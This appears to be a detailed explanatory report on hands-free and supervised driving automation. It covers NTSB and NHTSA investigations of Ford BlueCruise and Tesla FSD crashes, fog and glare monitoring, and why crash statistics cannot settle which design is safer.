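### Permitted speed and manageable speed

Ford allowed hands-free driving at up to 80 mph, but above 65 mph the Mach-E's cruise control would not slow for a stationary vehicle even if it had detected one. NHTSA's *Collisions Involving Ford BlueCruise* (2025) puts that threshold at 62 mph.

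That band covers ordinary freeway driving. The speed limit on Interstate 10 was 70 mph, so a driver could have obeyed it and still been going too fast for the cruise control to respond. "Stationary" here means a vehicle that the sensors have never registered as moving. A broken-down car that is already stopped when it comes into range counts as stationary, but a car that brakes to a halt in a queue while the Mach-E is following it does not.

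Ford set the cut-off to avoid false alarms, which become more likely at long range. If cruise control brakes at a fairly gentle 0.3 g, it must start about 470 feet away to stop from 65 mph, and about 710 feet away to stop from 80 mph. Ford could have kept the cut-off and lowered the maximum speed for hands-free driving.

The remaining protection was AEB, which is separate from the cruise control. Ford told the NTSB that, at highway speed and at night, it would not expect current systems that combine radar and cameras to detect a stationary vehicle with enough confidence to brake. The Philadelphia data support this. The car first registered the Elantra as a stationary object 0.4 seconds before impact, from about 49 feet away. The detection had a confidence of zero, and emergency braking required five. The car requested a collision warning only in the last 0.2 seconds.

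When Ford built these Mach-Es, the US government and the IIHS tested automatic emergency braking against a stopped car at no more than 25 mph, and Euro NCAP at no more than 50 mph. The Mach-E did well in all three programmes, but the results did not show how it would respond to a stopped car at 75 mph.

Even late braking would have helped. The NTSB calculated that a car traveling at 74 mph would hit a stationary vehicle at about 39 mph if it began emergency braking 146 feet away. According to a study the agency cites, that would cut the probability of serious or fatal injury from about 76 percent to less than 1 percent. Drivers could switch off automatic emergency braking and keep using BlueCruise until the next time they started the car. This is a weakness in the design, but it did not cause either crash because neither driver had switched the braking off.

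The Philadelphia work zone showed another way that a car can allow hands-free driving in conditions it cannot manage. Roadworks had narrowed the lanes from 12 feet to 11 and tightened the curve, but the road still met Ford's requirements for hands-free driving, so the mode stayed available. The car's map still gave the speed limit as 55 mph. Its camera could read the 45 mph signs, and Ford offered cruise control that adjusts to the posted limit, but drivers did not have to use it with BlueCruise. The NTSB inferred that this feature was off because the car was travelling more than 20 mph over the limit, which the feature would not have allowed.

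That function's tolerance was wide enough to defeat much of its purpose. With the function on, the driver could still have chosen to travel at 65 mph through a 45 mph work zone, with about 2.1 times the kinetic energy of a car at the limit.

Ford can argue that none of this breaks the rules of Level 2, because the driver is there to handle what the automation cannot, and SAE International's definitions support that. But the driver would have had to know about a cut-off that the manual did not mention, and know that emergency braking was unlikely to make up for it at night. The NTSB rejected the idea that drivers can be expected to weigh such limitations when choosing a speed.

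### What the NTSB asked Ford to change

The NTSB approved of the geofence because it does not depend on drivers following instructions, but criticised most of the rest of the system. It did consider Ford's use of a camera an improvement on systems that sense only force on the steering wheel.

It criticized Ford's monitoring for not effectively countering distraction. It also criticized Ford for letting drivers turn off AEB and use BlueCruise without the speed-limiting function, which itself allowed driving up to 20 mph over the limit, and for keeping hands-free driving available in work zones with reduced speed limits.

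The agency made two recommendations to Ford, both for new vehicles:

- The monitoring system should warn drivers about short distractions that add up over time, tell a look at the road from a look at a phone held in front of it, and time its warnings to keep drivers' eyes off the road as briefly as possible.
- BlueCruise should run only with AEB on, and its speed-limiting function should use tolerances that suit the system's abilities, the traffic and the complexity of the road.

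These requests are narrower than the criticisms. The NTSB did not ask Ford to lower the 80 mph ceiling or to make the cruise control respond to stationary vehicles above 65 mph. It asked Ford to manage speed better, but not to end hands-free driving in work zones. It left maximum speeds to federal guidelines that it wants the Department of Transportation to write. The recommendations also do not cover cars already on the road.

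Ford's spokesperson, Whitney Pineda, told WardsAuto that the investigation had found no quality defects or equipment failures in BlueCruise, that alcohol impairment was a key factor in the crashes, and that Ford would seriously consider the recommendations. The statement about alcohol is misleading for the San Antonio crash, in which a Ford Mach-E hit a stationary Honda on Interstate 10. The Honda's driver was impaired, which may explain why the car was stationary, but police found no signs of intoxication in the Mach-E's driver.

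No equipment failed, but that hardly helps Ford's case, because the NTSB objected to the design. The cruise control was meant to disregard stationary vehicles at that speed, and the timer was meant to restart after a fifth of a second. Jacobs reports in *Ford's hands-free BlueCruise under federal safety review following fatal crashes* that Ford likewise told regulators that its safeguards had worked as designed and that most incidents came from inattention or misuse.

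### NHTSA's investigation

NHTSA opened its own investigation in April 2024 and in January 2025 upgraded it to an engineering analysis, a more detailed stage. It covered an estimated 129,222 Mach-Es from model years 2021 to 2024. NHTSA said that difficulty detecting stationary vehicles at highway speed and at night appeared to be a factor in the collisions and in several near misses.

Investigators also examined other Ford models. Ford told them that about 2.5 million of its vehicles had some form of partial automation, most of them with a hands-on system called Lane Centering Assist. Across these vehicles, NHTSA identified 32 crashes and 2,004 reports that did not involve a crash. Besides the two fatal collisions, it found four in which a Ford hit a stopped or slow vehicle or another stationary object in its lane. Two involved Mach-Es with BlueCruise and two involved models with the hands-on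 system. Many owners who had not crashed also said they had to brake hard because cruise control unexpectedly failed to slow for a stopped or slow vehicle.

The weakness therefore does not depend on hands-free driving. Both systems use the same kind of cruise control, and a driver with hands on the wheel can be just as surprised when it fails to brake. Drivers with their hands on the wheel may respond sooner, but six collisions are far too few to show whether this is so.

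Drivers' reports also need checking against the car's data. The Wall Street Journal's *Hands-Free Driving Systems Confuse Drivers, but Carmakers Push for More* describes an F-150 pickup that hit a guardrail and rolled over near Toledo, Ohio, in May 2025. The driver's wife, a Ford engineer, told the company that BlueCruise would not turn off. Ford replied that neither BlueCruise nor the cruise control had been active for the last 20 seconds, and that the driver had fully pressed the accelerator. Ford says nine of the roughly three dozen crashes among the reports involved hands-free BlueCruise.

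In June 2025, NHTSA asked Ford to justify any rule that restricts BlueCruise's braking by speed or type of hazard, including the thresholds Ford chose and the alternatives it considered (*Information Request ID EA25001-01*, 2025). NHTSA also asked how the system operates differently in construction zones, poor light and bad weather, and where lanes diverge. Other questions covered which activities Ford considers acceptable while a driver's hands are off the wheel, and how many miles customers have driven with BlueCruise on.

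The answers would allow a much better test of the geofence than two fatal crashes do. With mileage for each version, investigators could begin to compare crash rates inside and outside the approved zones, although the effects of hands-free use and road type would still be hard to separate. The investigation was still open in early 2026. That January, NHTSA's administrator, Jonathan Morrison, told a conference that people using such systems are still driving.

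### Do approved roads make drivers less attentive?

A geofence might even do harm inside its boundary. If automated steering is available on one road but not the next, a driver could reasonably conclude that the first road is safe. The NTSB cites research suggesting that drivers disengage from driving more in situations they regard as less risky, and a quiet freeway with a hands-free symbol on the dashboard is likely to seem like one.

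The best-known evidence is a survey by Mueller, Cicchino and Calvanelli of the IIHS, first released in 2022. They questioned regular users of GM's Super Cruise, Tesla's Autopilot and Nissan's ProPILOT Assist. Users of all three said they were more likely to do other things while using the system than while driving unaided, and believed it was safer to do so. The share who were comfortable treating their car as fully self-driving ranged from 12 percent among Nissan owners to 52 percent among Super Cruise owners. Those who were more comfortable doing so also reported doing more things unrelated to driving.

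Super Cruise was the only one of the three systems with a geofence and the only one that let drivers take their hands off the wheel. The result fits the theory that official permission makes drivers overconfident, but the survey cannot separate the effects of the map, hands-free driving, and the kind of person who buys a Cadillac. The figure for Tesla owners was also much closer to Super Cruise's than to Nissan's, although Autopilot had no geofence. Drivers can evidently overtrust a system even without an approved zone. The systems have changed since the survey, so the percentages describe the owners of several years ago.

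Ford had seen signs of the problem before it sold BlueCruise. In 2018 it asked more than 40 people to drive a Cadillac with Super Cruise on a highway near Grand Rapids, Michigan. According to documents reviewed by The Wall Street Journal, one in four wrongly believed that the system would bring the car back if it veered out of its lane, and 80 percent missed the first flashing green light, the signal to take the wheel. Some worried that they would become complacent. In Ford's 2019 study of its own prototype, 60 percent held the same mistaken belief, and 10 percent did not respond to the first prompts to take over.

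Ford says it improved the displays and messages before launch, and that nearly all participants understood the critical features after one session. GM says the 2018 results do not reflect its current system. Both replies are plausible, since first-time users make mistakes that owners soon stop making. But they only address misunderstanding, and the San Antonio driver seems to have understood BlueCruise well enough. Familiarity may have made him more willing to look at the screen.

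More recent research suggests that smooth steering itself causes distraction. In a 2025 study by Reagan and colleagues at the IIHS and MIT, which the NTSB summarises, drivers did considerably more things unrelated to driving with a newer system that steered for longer without interruption than with an older one from the same manufacturer. This is a problem for anyone choosing an ODD, because the wide lanes, gentle curves and clear markings that make a highway suitable for automation also mean that drivers rarely have to intervene.

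In *Opening Remarks on the Fatal Crashes*, NTSB chair Jennifer Homendy said she uses adaptive cruise control in her Subaru but avoids lane centring because she knows she would get distracted.

A modest loss of attention could cancel automation's benefit. With the invented crash rates used earlier, automation cuts the overall rate from 2 to 1.5 if drivers watch the road for 90 percent of their automated miles, but the gain disappears if hands-free permission lowers that share to 80 percent. Nobody has published the real figures for BlueCruise or Super Cruise, and no study described here compares the same system with and without a geofence. There is fairly good evidence that hands-free systems encourage inattention, but the evidence that the geofence itself does so is weak.

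### Finer limits

Supporters of enforced limits can accept all of this and still keep the geofence. In both BlueCruise cases, the failure was in how the system handled speed and driver attention within the boundary. Removing the geofence would not have helped either driver, because both were on interstates, the kind of road that a careful driver would choose and that Tesla's manual recommended for Autopilot. A system that let drivers decide where to use it would have engaged there too, and also on roads with crossing traffic.

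Ford could make speed part of the ODD in a more demanding way. Let $v_p$ be the posted limit, $t$ a small tolerance, and $v_s$ the highest speed at which the cruise control will respond to a stationary vehicle. The hands-free ceiling would then be

$$v_{\max} = \min(v_p + t,\ v_s).$$

With a tolerance of 5 mph and $v_s$ at 65 mph, the ceiling would have been 65 mph in San Antonio and 50 mph in Philadelphia. At 50 mph, the Mach-E would have been close to the speeds at which Euro NCAP had tested its brakes. The NTSB concluded that at 45 mph its collision systems would have been more likely to warn the driver sooner or reduce the severity of the crash. The benefit in San Antonio is less certain, because at 65 mph or below the cruise control could have braked for the Honda only if its sensors had recognised it as a hazard in the dark.

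Under such a rule, a car doing 65 mph on a Texas interstate would annoy the drivers behind it and probably its owner, who could press the accelerator. The system would then switch to hands-required mode at 65 mph instead of 80. That might be good, because the driver would have their hands on the wheel at speeds where the cruise control does not respond to a stopped car. But Ford would also need to lower the 113 mph ceiling of hands-required mode, or the limit would just move fast drivers from one mode to the other.

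Stricter monitoring would address both drivers' behaviour. A system that added up glances would have treated the San Antonio driver's last five seconds as continued distraction, and one that recognised a phone at the top of the steering wheel could have warned the Philadelphia driver. Neither change depends on the map, so manufacturers could make both on every road where their systems run.

The NTSB considers it more effective to design automation that keeps the driver involved from the start. One method is shared steering. The driver can nudge the car within its lane without switching the system off, and can feel that the system holds its line less precisely. Research that the agency cites found that this keeps drivers more engaged. The method works only while drivers have their hands on the wheel, but Ford and GM market their systems as hands-free.

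## Can the car tell when visibility has fallen below what it can handle?

Cars can measure visibility to some extent, but the systems on sale often warn the driver very late or not at all when camera visibility deteriorates. A map gives the road type miles in advance, but the car has to sense fog, dust and glare, often with the same cameras that these conditions impair. If a camera cannot pick out a stopped truck in fog, the software may report that it has detected no vehicle, just as it would on an empty road. To recognise that it has left its ODD, the car has to work out whether it would detect a truck if one were there.

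NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), part of its investigation of Tesla's FSD, counts only conditions that the car cannot clear or compensate for. Wipers can clear ordinary rain, headlights can light a dark road, and a camera can adjust its exposure to some bright light, which leaves fog, airborne dust and strong glare. Mercedes's Drive Pilot avoided part of the difficulty by not operating in any rain, but a car meant to drive through mist but not thick fog has to measure how thick the fog is.

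### How a car monitors its conditions

Engineers call this runtime monitoring. While the automation is on, software keeps checking that the conditions are still inside the ODD, in four steps:

1. Estimate the conditions, such as how far ahead it is possible to see.
2. Estimate how well the sensors are working, for instance whether low sun has washed out the picture.
3. Compare both estimates with thresholds that engineers set in advance.
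4. If either falls short, warn the driver, slow down, hand over control or stop.

Fog is the easiest of these conditions to put a number on. Panwar, Varshney and Patil (2026), in *FogDrive*, use the standard definition of visibility, the distance at which an object's contrast drops to 5 percent of its value in clear air. In even fog, contrast shrinks with distance $d$ by a factor of $e^{-\beta d}$, where $\beta$ measures the fog's density, so the visibility is

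$$V = \frac{\ln 20}{\beta} \approx \frac{3}{\beta}.$$

A car with two forward cameras can estimate $\beta$ as it drives by measuring its distance to an object and how much the object's contrast increases as the car approaches. If a road sign's contrast doubles while the car gets 14 metres closer, $\beta$ is $\ln 2 / 14$, or about 0.05 per metre, and visibility is about 60 metres. *Estimating Fog Parameters from a Sequence of Stereo Images* (Ding and Mota, 2025) describes a fuller method that allows for patchy fog and was tested on more than 40 minutes of driving in real fog. Any such method needs visible objects, and there are few of them in thick fog.

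Setting the threshold is harder than measuring the fog. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026), which deals with automated aircraft landing, points out that the limits written for a whole system do not always match the limits of the data its software was trained on. In their fog experiments, Panwar and colleagues simulated the same traffic scenes in clear air and in three densities of fog. Software trained only on clear pictures found 62 percent of the marked vehicles in clear air and 25 percent when visibility was 50 metres. The same software trained on foggy pictures found 59 percent in that fog. Retraining thus brought conditions that had been far outside the software's limits almost within them, so a manufacturer would have to reset its threshold whenever it retrained the software. These results come from simulations that included no pedestrians.

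Glare has no comparable scale. In another simulation, *On the Assessment of Sensitivity of Autonomous Vehicle Perception* (2026) found that small changes in the sun's height could greatly affect what the software perceived, although the scene also included a stop sign that had been tampered with. A rule such as "hand over when the sun is below ten degrees" would therefore be crude.

### Missed detections and false alarms

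A more cautious monitor misses fewer real problems but raises more false alarms. *Evidence of Absence* (2026) measured this trade-off for a system that listens for vehicles hidden from the car's cameras. An existing method detected every hidden vehicle before it came into view, by 2.3 seconds on average, but raised false alarms at a rate of 350 an hour, or about one every ten seconds. A more selective method cut that rate to 107 an hour but missed 12 percent of the vehicles, and its average warning was 1.7 seconds. Few drivers would put up with either false-alarm rate, though both are rough estimates because the recordings included only about six minutes without a hazard.

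Fog can make a monitor miss more of the cases it should flag and also raise more false alarms. *Lost in Fog* (2026) tested a monitor on driving software that explains its decisions in words. The monitor compared the software's explanation for a clear picture with its explanation for the same picture with fog added, and raised an alarm if the two differed markedly. It caught 77 percent of the cases it should have flagged in light fog and 60 percent in heavy fog, while its false-alarm rate rose from 4 to 10 percent. Its score for separating good cases from bad ones across all possible thresholds fell from 0.86 to 0.75, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guesswork, so a different threshold could not have made up for the loss. The method cannot yet be used on the road, because a car in fog has no clear picture of the same scene.

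Cars already on sale often give no sign that their perception is poor. In *Silence Is Not Assurance*, Yang, Ding and colleagues (2026) studied the dashboard symbol that shows whether lane-keeping assistance has detected the lane markings, using about 11 hours of ordinary driving in 13 models from three manufacturers. They had no true record of when the markings were hard to see, so they inferred it from three imperfect signals: the symbol, the confidence of a separate vision system watching the same road, and the driver's steering. They estimated that the symbol indicated a problem in only 47 percent of the seconds when the markings were hard to see, while the separate system flagged 80 percent. In half of the longer spells when the separate system had low confidence, the symbol never changed. When the symbol showed no problem despite that system's low confidence and the driver was not steering,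 the car's position in its lane varied about 60 percent more over the next three seconds than when the two systems agreed.

The 47 percent estimate assumes that errors in the three signals are independent. Glare that affected both cameras at once would break that assumption. But the manufacturers differed widely in how often their cars reported a problem, which suggests that some of the failures to report were a design choice. Manufacturers have a reason to limit warnings, because drivers who get repeated false ones may ignore them or switch the system off.

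Poor visibility can also make software detect things that do not exist. In robot navigation tests, *Reliability-Guided Depth Fusion for Glare-Resilient Navigation Costmaps* (2026) found that severe glare caused nearly seven emergency stops per ten metres, and only 29 percent of runs succeeded. When the software gave less weight to readings it rated unreliable, there was less than one stop per ten metres and 91 percent of runs succeeded. The results do not carry over directly to cars, but they show that an estimate of sensor quality can improve driving as well as trigger a warning.

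### Why a warning can come too late

Suppose a car is travelling at 65 mph, or 29 metres per second, in fog with 60 metres of visibility. This is about the same fog as on the rural road in the first example, where visibility was 200 feet. The driver takes 1.5 seconds to react and then brakes at 6 metres per second squared, a little less than a hard stop on dry tarmac, since fog often leaves roads damp. The distance needed to stop is

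$$29 \times 1.5 + \frac{29^2}{2 \times 6} \approx 114 \text{ metres}.$$

Now a stationary car comes into view 60 metres ahead, and the automation warns the driver immediately. The driver travels about 44 metres before touching the brake, then hits the stationary car at about 57 mph. If the warning comes half a second later, the impact is at 64 mph, so the driver has hardly slowed. Even if the automation braked with no delay, the impact would be at about 25 mph, so no warning given once the stationary car is visible can prevent this crash.

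The car therefore has to respond to the fog before there is any obstacle to detect. With reaction time $t$, braking rate $a$ and visibility $V$, the highest speed from which the driver can stop within the visible distance is

$$v_V = -at + \sqrt{a^2t^2 + 2aV}.$$

For 60 metres, this comes to 19.3 metres per second, or about 43 mph.

| Visibility | Highest speed that allows a stop |
|---|---|
| 165 metres | 81 mph |
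| 114 metres | 65 mph |
| 100 metres | 60 mph |
| 60 metres | 43 mph |
| 50 metres | 38 mph |
| 30 metres | 27 mph |

Slowing from 65 to 43 mph at a comfortable 2 metres per second squared takes about five seconds and 120 metres, twice the distance anyone can see in this fog. A car that waits to slow until visibility has dropped to 60 metres will therefore be going too fast for several seconds. One that starts slowing when visibility falls below 114 metres can usually keep pace with fog that thickens gradually, though it would have to brake harder on entering a dense bank. *From Safety-Driven Redundancy to Value-Driven Architecture* (2026), which is about Level 4 vehicles, describes monitoring of this kind, in which software detects that a limit is approaching and restricts what the vehicle does before its performance becomes unsafe.

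Lowering the speed is one way to enforce the ODD, because the limit combines speed and visibility. In 60 metres of visibility, 65 mph is outside the ODD but 43 mph is inside, so the car can slow down instead of switching off the automation or handing over suddenly. $v_V$ would then be a further cap on top of the hands-free ceiling suggested earlier for Ford's BlueCruise. As visibility approaches zero, so does the permitted speed, and the car has to stop somewhere safe or hand over.

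The speeds in the table are optimistic because they assume that a driver or camera recognises a hazard as soon as 5 percent of its contrast remains. In the simulated fog, software trained in clear weather missed most of the vehicles. For automation, $V$ should be the distance at which the software reliably detects a hazard, which may be much shorter than how far a person can see. Slowing down also carries a risk on a freeway, where the driver behind may be going 65 mph in the same fog.

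### NHTSA's investigation of Full Self-Driving

Since October 2024, NHTSA has been examining whether Tesla's software detects poor visibility in time. Its *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2024) opened the investigation after four crashes in which a Tesla entered an area of sun glare, fog or airborne dust with FSD on. One crash killed a pedestrian, and another involved a reported injury. CBS News reports that the pedestrian was killed by a 2021 Model Y in Rimrock, Arizona, in November 2023.

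In its *Information Request ID PE24031-01* (2024), NHTSA told Tesla that the drivers in these crashes may not have known they were "responsible for selection of the operational design domain". Tesla had said in the Mountain View case that drivers were responsible for choosing the conditions for using the automation.

On March 18, 2026, NHTSA upgraded the case to an engineering analysis, EA26-002, and widened it from about 2.4 million vehicles to an estimated 3,203,754. By then it had identified nine crashes, still with one death and one injury. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) focuses on degradation detection, the software meant to detect when visibility is too poor for the cameras and warn the driver. Tesla developed this software when it began removing radar from its cars in mid-2021. In the crashes NHTSA reviewed, the software did not detect common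 conditions that impaired the cameras, or gave no alert until immediately before the crash. NHTSA found more such crashes in Tesla's responses, and in each one FSD had also lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

Tesla started work on an update to the software on June 28, 2024, seven months after the Rimrock crash and one day after reporting the crash to NHTSA. By Tesla's analysis, the update "may have affected 3 of the 9" crashes if the cars had had it. This is weaker than saying it would have prevented them, since an earlier alert could still have left the driver too little time. The analysis implies that Tesla found no likely effect in the other six. In March 2026, NHTSA still did not know when Tesla had released the update or which cars had received it.

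The count of nine may be too low. Tesla told NHTSA that gaps in the company's data and labelling had kept it from identifying crashes consistently, and the agency believes this could have led to under-reporting. The agency is also analysing six more recent incidents. NHTSA is asking whether the warning works, and a crash in which the warning came too late or not at all is evidence about that, whatever the overall crash rate. Nine crashes cannot show that FSD is worse in fog than human drivers.

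NHTSA has also changed its description of the problem. In 2024 it described a failure "to react appropriately" to reduced visibility, but by 2026 it described a failure to detect the degraded state and warn the driver. If a recall followed the newer wording closely, Tesla might satisfy it with earlier alerts, without changing the car's speed in fog.

### NHTSA's questions and Tesla's answers

NHTSA's request of July 2, 2026 has 24 parts and covers each step of runtime monitoring. NHTSA asked how long FSD takes to recognise fog or glare once it comes into view, how long it then takes to alert the driver, and how long after the alert it switches off. The agency requested the thresholds used in two versions of the detection software, along with each version's counts of correct detections, misses and false alarms. It also asked about changes since April 2023 meant to reduce false braking in poor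 visibility, and whether they had caused the software to miss more real hazards.

In 2024, Tesla changed the "FSD Degraded" message from red to yellow and removed its chime. Tesla may have wanted to avoid annoying drivers with false alarms, but its reasons are not public. A driver looking out of the side window can easily miss a silent message, and in the worked example a half-second delay used up nearly all the remaining braking distance.

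NHTSA also asked Tesla whether its public claims were accurate. Tesla had posted that FSD "can drive in whiteout conditions". Musk had replied to a post about FSD's problems with fog, rain and direct sunlight by writing that it "can operate in all conditions". A driver who believed these posts rather than the warnings in Tesla's manual would have little reason to switch FSD off when fog appeared.

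On the day it sent these questions, NHTSA closed a separate inquiry into needless braking. According to Reuters' *U.S. closes 2022 probe into 695,000 Tesla vehicles over unexpected braking* (2026), the agency had found a low demonstrated hazard to drivers. That inquiry was not specifically about fog or glare, but the two decisions suggest that NHTSA is currently more worried about missed warnings than about needless braking.

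Tesla's full response was due on August 12. At Tesla's request, NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026) moved the deadline for eight of the 24 answers to September 23, including those on the crash records, the design of the alerts, the reduction of false braking and an internal document about radar. Outsiders may never be able to read much of what Tesla sent. Land Line's *Tesla ‘self-driving’ feature under scrutiny as feds ramp up investigation* reports that nearly all of the 55 documents on the investigation's page were either completely redacted or contained Tesla's requests for redaction. As of early December 2026, NHTSA does not appear to have closed the case or announced a recall, and Tesla's answers do not appear to be public.

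### Cameras alone, or cameras with radar

Tesla gave NHTSA the internal document, called "Radar Saves Us", during the first stage of the investigation, and the agency now wants the emails, test records and safety assessments behind it. NHTSA considers it particularly relevant to what Tesla understood about the limits of relying on cameras alone. Electrek (2026) argues that the request focuses the investigation directly on Tesla's decision to remove radar. The title suggests that someone at Tesla saw a use for radar, but it doesn't show what the tests found.

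Jalopnik's *NHTSA Steps Up Investigation Into Tesla FSD In Low Visibility Conditions* quotes two reasons Musk has given for the decision. He wrote that "vision became so good that radar actually reduced SNR" (signal-to-noise ratio, the share of useful information in the sensor data). He also argued that people drive with eyes and a brain, so cameras and a neural network are the right basis for a general solution.

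Ford's experience with BlueCruise also suggests that adding radar does not guarantee detection, since Ford did not expect radar and cameras together to reliably detect a stopped vehicle at highway speed at night. The comparison with human eyes is a weaker argument, because people also crash in fog and glare. Jalopnik asks why a carmaker would limit itself to human senses when it can buy better ones.

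The fog simulations by Panwar and colleagues support part of Tesla's case. Training their camera software on foggy pictures restored much of the performance it had lost in fog, and Tesla has a huge supply of pictures. But training cannot recover light that never reached the lens, and in the densest fog even the retrained software could not detect vehicles between 50 and 100 metres away.

Fog has little effect on radar but can severely weaken lidar's signal, although Jalopnik also says that low visibility has little effect on either. A car radar's waves are about 4 millimetres long, roughly a hundred times the width of the largest fog droplets, so they pass through almost undisturbed. Lidar uses light, which fog weakens on the way out and again on the way back. In the densest simulated fog, an object 36 metres away would return only about 1 percent of the light it would in clear air, and beyond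 that distance the lidar detected essentially nothing. A car at 65 mph travels 36 metres in little more than a second.

In these simulations, adding radar to cameras and lidar improved detection slightly at every fog density. In the densest fog, the detection score rose from 0.655 to 0.663 on a scale from 0 to 1. The test probably understates what radar could do, because the simulated radar faced forward and covered only 43 percent of the vehicles the software was supposed to find. On the other hand, the simulation assumed that fog did not affect radar at all. There is no evidence here that radar would greatly improve a car's performance in fog. The simulation did not test glare, where radar should help more because it does not use light.

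Radar may be more valuable as a check on the cameras than as a better way to find vehicles. If it detects something 90 metres ahead and the cameras show an empty road, either the radar is wrong or the cameras are failing. A car that relies on cameras alone has to judge the quality of its pictures from the pictures themselves. Musk objects that conflicts between radar and cameras confuse the software, and they do if it has to decide at once which sensor is right. But a car in fog can slow down when the sensors disagree, which is a reasonable precaution whichever one is wrong.

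On an earnings call in April 2025, Tesla described a breakthrough called "direct photon-counting", which it said eliminates the degradation that glare causes. The name suggests that the software works from the sensor's raw light readings rather than a processed picture. NHTSA has asked which cars have it and whether it would have helped in the nine crashes. Even if it works perfectly, it would not help much in fog or dust, which scatter the light from a distant car before it reaches the camera.

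Tesla has also begun to adjust speed. Teslarati lists better speed handling in bad weather among the improvements in version 15 of FSD. Tesla has not said how much the car slows or at what visibility, so outsiders cannot check whether it would drive at 43 mph or 60 mph in the fog of the worked example. Many of the cars under investigation may not get the change. According to *Tesla FSD v15 starts rolling out in US*, cars with Tesla's previous-generation computer run a cut-down version 14, and Tesla has not said whether they will receive version 15.

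## What crash statistics can and cannot say about the two designs

Raw crash counts cannot show which design is safer. According to the NTSB, Tesla reported 2,439 crashes involving Level 2 systems to NHTSA between July 2021 and December 2025, and Ford reported 35. But the two companies' customers drive different distances with automation on, and on different roads, and Tesla learns of a far larger share of its crashes than Ford does.

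Write $d$ for the share of crashes that a manufacturer learns of, $M_k$ for the miles its customers drive with automation on roads of type $k$, and $r_k$ for the crash rate there. The number of reports is then

$$N = d \sum_k M_k\, r_k.$$

The dispute over the two designs is about $r_k$. NHTSA publishes $N$, but it does not require manufacturers to report $M_k$ and has no measure of $d$.

### The road-mix problem

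The following crash rates per million miles are invented. The geofenced system runs only on freeways, and owners of the open system split their automated miles evenly between freeways and city streets.

| | Freeways | City streets | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geofenced system | 1.0 | Unavailable | 1.0 |
| Open system | 0.9 | 3.6 | 2.25 |
| People driving by hand, on an even split | 1.0 | 4.0 | 2.5 |

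The open system is 10 percent safer than the geofenced one on freeways, the only roads where both run, even though its average crash rate is more than twice as high. It is also 10 percent safer than people driving by hand on each kind of road, while the geofenced system only matches them on freeways. A company could still advertise the geofenced system as 60 percent safer than human drivers by comparing its crash rate of 1.0 with their average of 2.5 across both kinds of road.

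The owner of a car with a geofence still drives the city miles by hand, so crashes on those miles count toward the car's total. Over an even split of roads, the car with the geofence has 2.5 crashes per million miles and the car with the open system has 2.25. The open system has the lower total as long as its city rate stays below 4.1, which is slightly worse than the rate for a person driving by hand. The most useful number in this dispute is therefore the crash rate of supervised automation on ordinary streets, compared with hand driving on the same streets.

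### What manufacturers have to report

Most public data on Level 2 crashes come from NHTSA's Standing General Order, which the agency issued in 2021 to help it find safety defects. The *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), in force since June 16, 2025, requires a manufacturer to report a crash within five days of learning of it if its Level 2 system was on at any time in the 30 seconds before impact. This requirement applies only if someone died or went to hospital, an airbag deployed, or a vehicle hit a pedestrian, cyclist or similar road user.

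Before the amendment, manufacturers also had to report Level 2 crashes whose only serious result was that a vehicle needed towing. NHTSA now requires those reports only for Level 3 and above, so counts from before and after June 2025 are not comparable. *Tesla's record month* (Lambert, 2026) reports that Tesla's monthly count still reached a record 236 in July 2026, including four fatal crashes. The narrower rule makes that record more striking, but FSD use was also growing fast, with Tesla's running total rising from 6.4 billion miles in November 2025 to 16.7 billion in October 2026.

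Under the order, NHTSA treats a system as engaged even if the car blocked the driver's attempt to switch it on. This affects geofenced systems in particular. If a driver presses the button just outside the boundary, keeps steering by hand and crashes within 30 seconds, the crash counts as a Level 2 crash.

NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting*, the agency's guide to the data, warns that the crash counts don't account for fleet size, mileage or operating domain. In a letter released in June by Senator Markey's office (2026), Senators Edward Markey and Richard Blumenthal complained that NHTSA regards the order as an early-warning system and not a basis for comparing companies. Counts without mileage can provide early warning, but they can't show which of the two designs is safer.

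### Why Ford's count is so low

Ford learned of 16 of its 35 crashes from drivers or their representatives. NHTSA's records give no source for another 11 and list the cars' own data links as the source for only two. One of those two happened while Ford was testing a system under development, and the other was reported by the driver, according to the written account.

Ford's cars send the company a lot of data, but they don't report whether the airbags have deployed. Ford learned of the fatal San Antonio crash almost two weeks later, from a post on an online forum, and of the Philadelphia crash about a month later, when NTSB investigators contacted it. Tesla's cars alerted the company to 83 percent of the crashes it reported.

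The rest of the industry looks more like Ford. Tesla filed about 85 percent of all Level 2 reports, the next-highest manufacturer filed 99, and nine manufacturers filed fewer than ten each. Yet more than half of the 2023 models from nine large manufacturers other than Tesla could steer and control their speed at the same time. The NTSB concluded that the database probably misses many crashes, and recommended that NHTSA require new Level 2 cars to automatically notify their manufacturer of any reportable crash.

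Suppose one company learns of 95 percent of its crashes and another learns of 10 percent. If their systems are equally safe and cover equal distances on the same roads, the first company will report more than nine times as many crashes. Nobody has measured the real percentages, so the comparison between Tesla and Ford can't be corrected for them.

### The field that Tesla withholds

Each report has a field for whether the car was inside its operational design domain. NHTSA lets manufacturers request confidentiality for that field, the automation version and the written account of the crash. Tesla withheld all three for the fatal crash in Naples, Florida, and *Tracking the fatal Tesla Autopilot and FSD crashes hidden in its data* (Lambert, 2026) found that it does so on virtually every report. GM, Ford, Honda and Toyota withhold almost none of their written accounts, so it is hard to see how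 publishing its own would harm Tesla commercially.

Without the field, outsiders cannot test whether drivers who choose unsuitable conditions crash more. Road type is still public but is a poor substitute if the version is secret, because a crash at a city junction is inside FSD's stated domain and outside Autopilot's, and outsiders often can't tell which system was on.

NHTSA can read the withheld fields. It tells manufacturers to keep confidentiality requests narrow and can reject those requests. The two senators asked why it lets Tesla redact so much. Even if the fields were published, the answers would not be fully comparable, because each manufacturer uses its own definition of the domain.

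*Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans* (Motorhead, 2026), a newsletter by the Tesla critic Brad Munchen, compares crashes by road type in the first nine months of 2026 with the same months of 2025. Airbag crashes involving Tesla's driver assistance rose by 160 percent on highways, to 536, and by 186 percent on other roads, to 414. The share of FSD miles driven off highways rose from 36 to 42 percent between Tesla's reports of November 2025 and October 2026. Munchen links the growing number of crashes to city driving.

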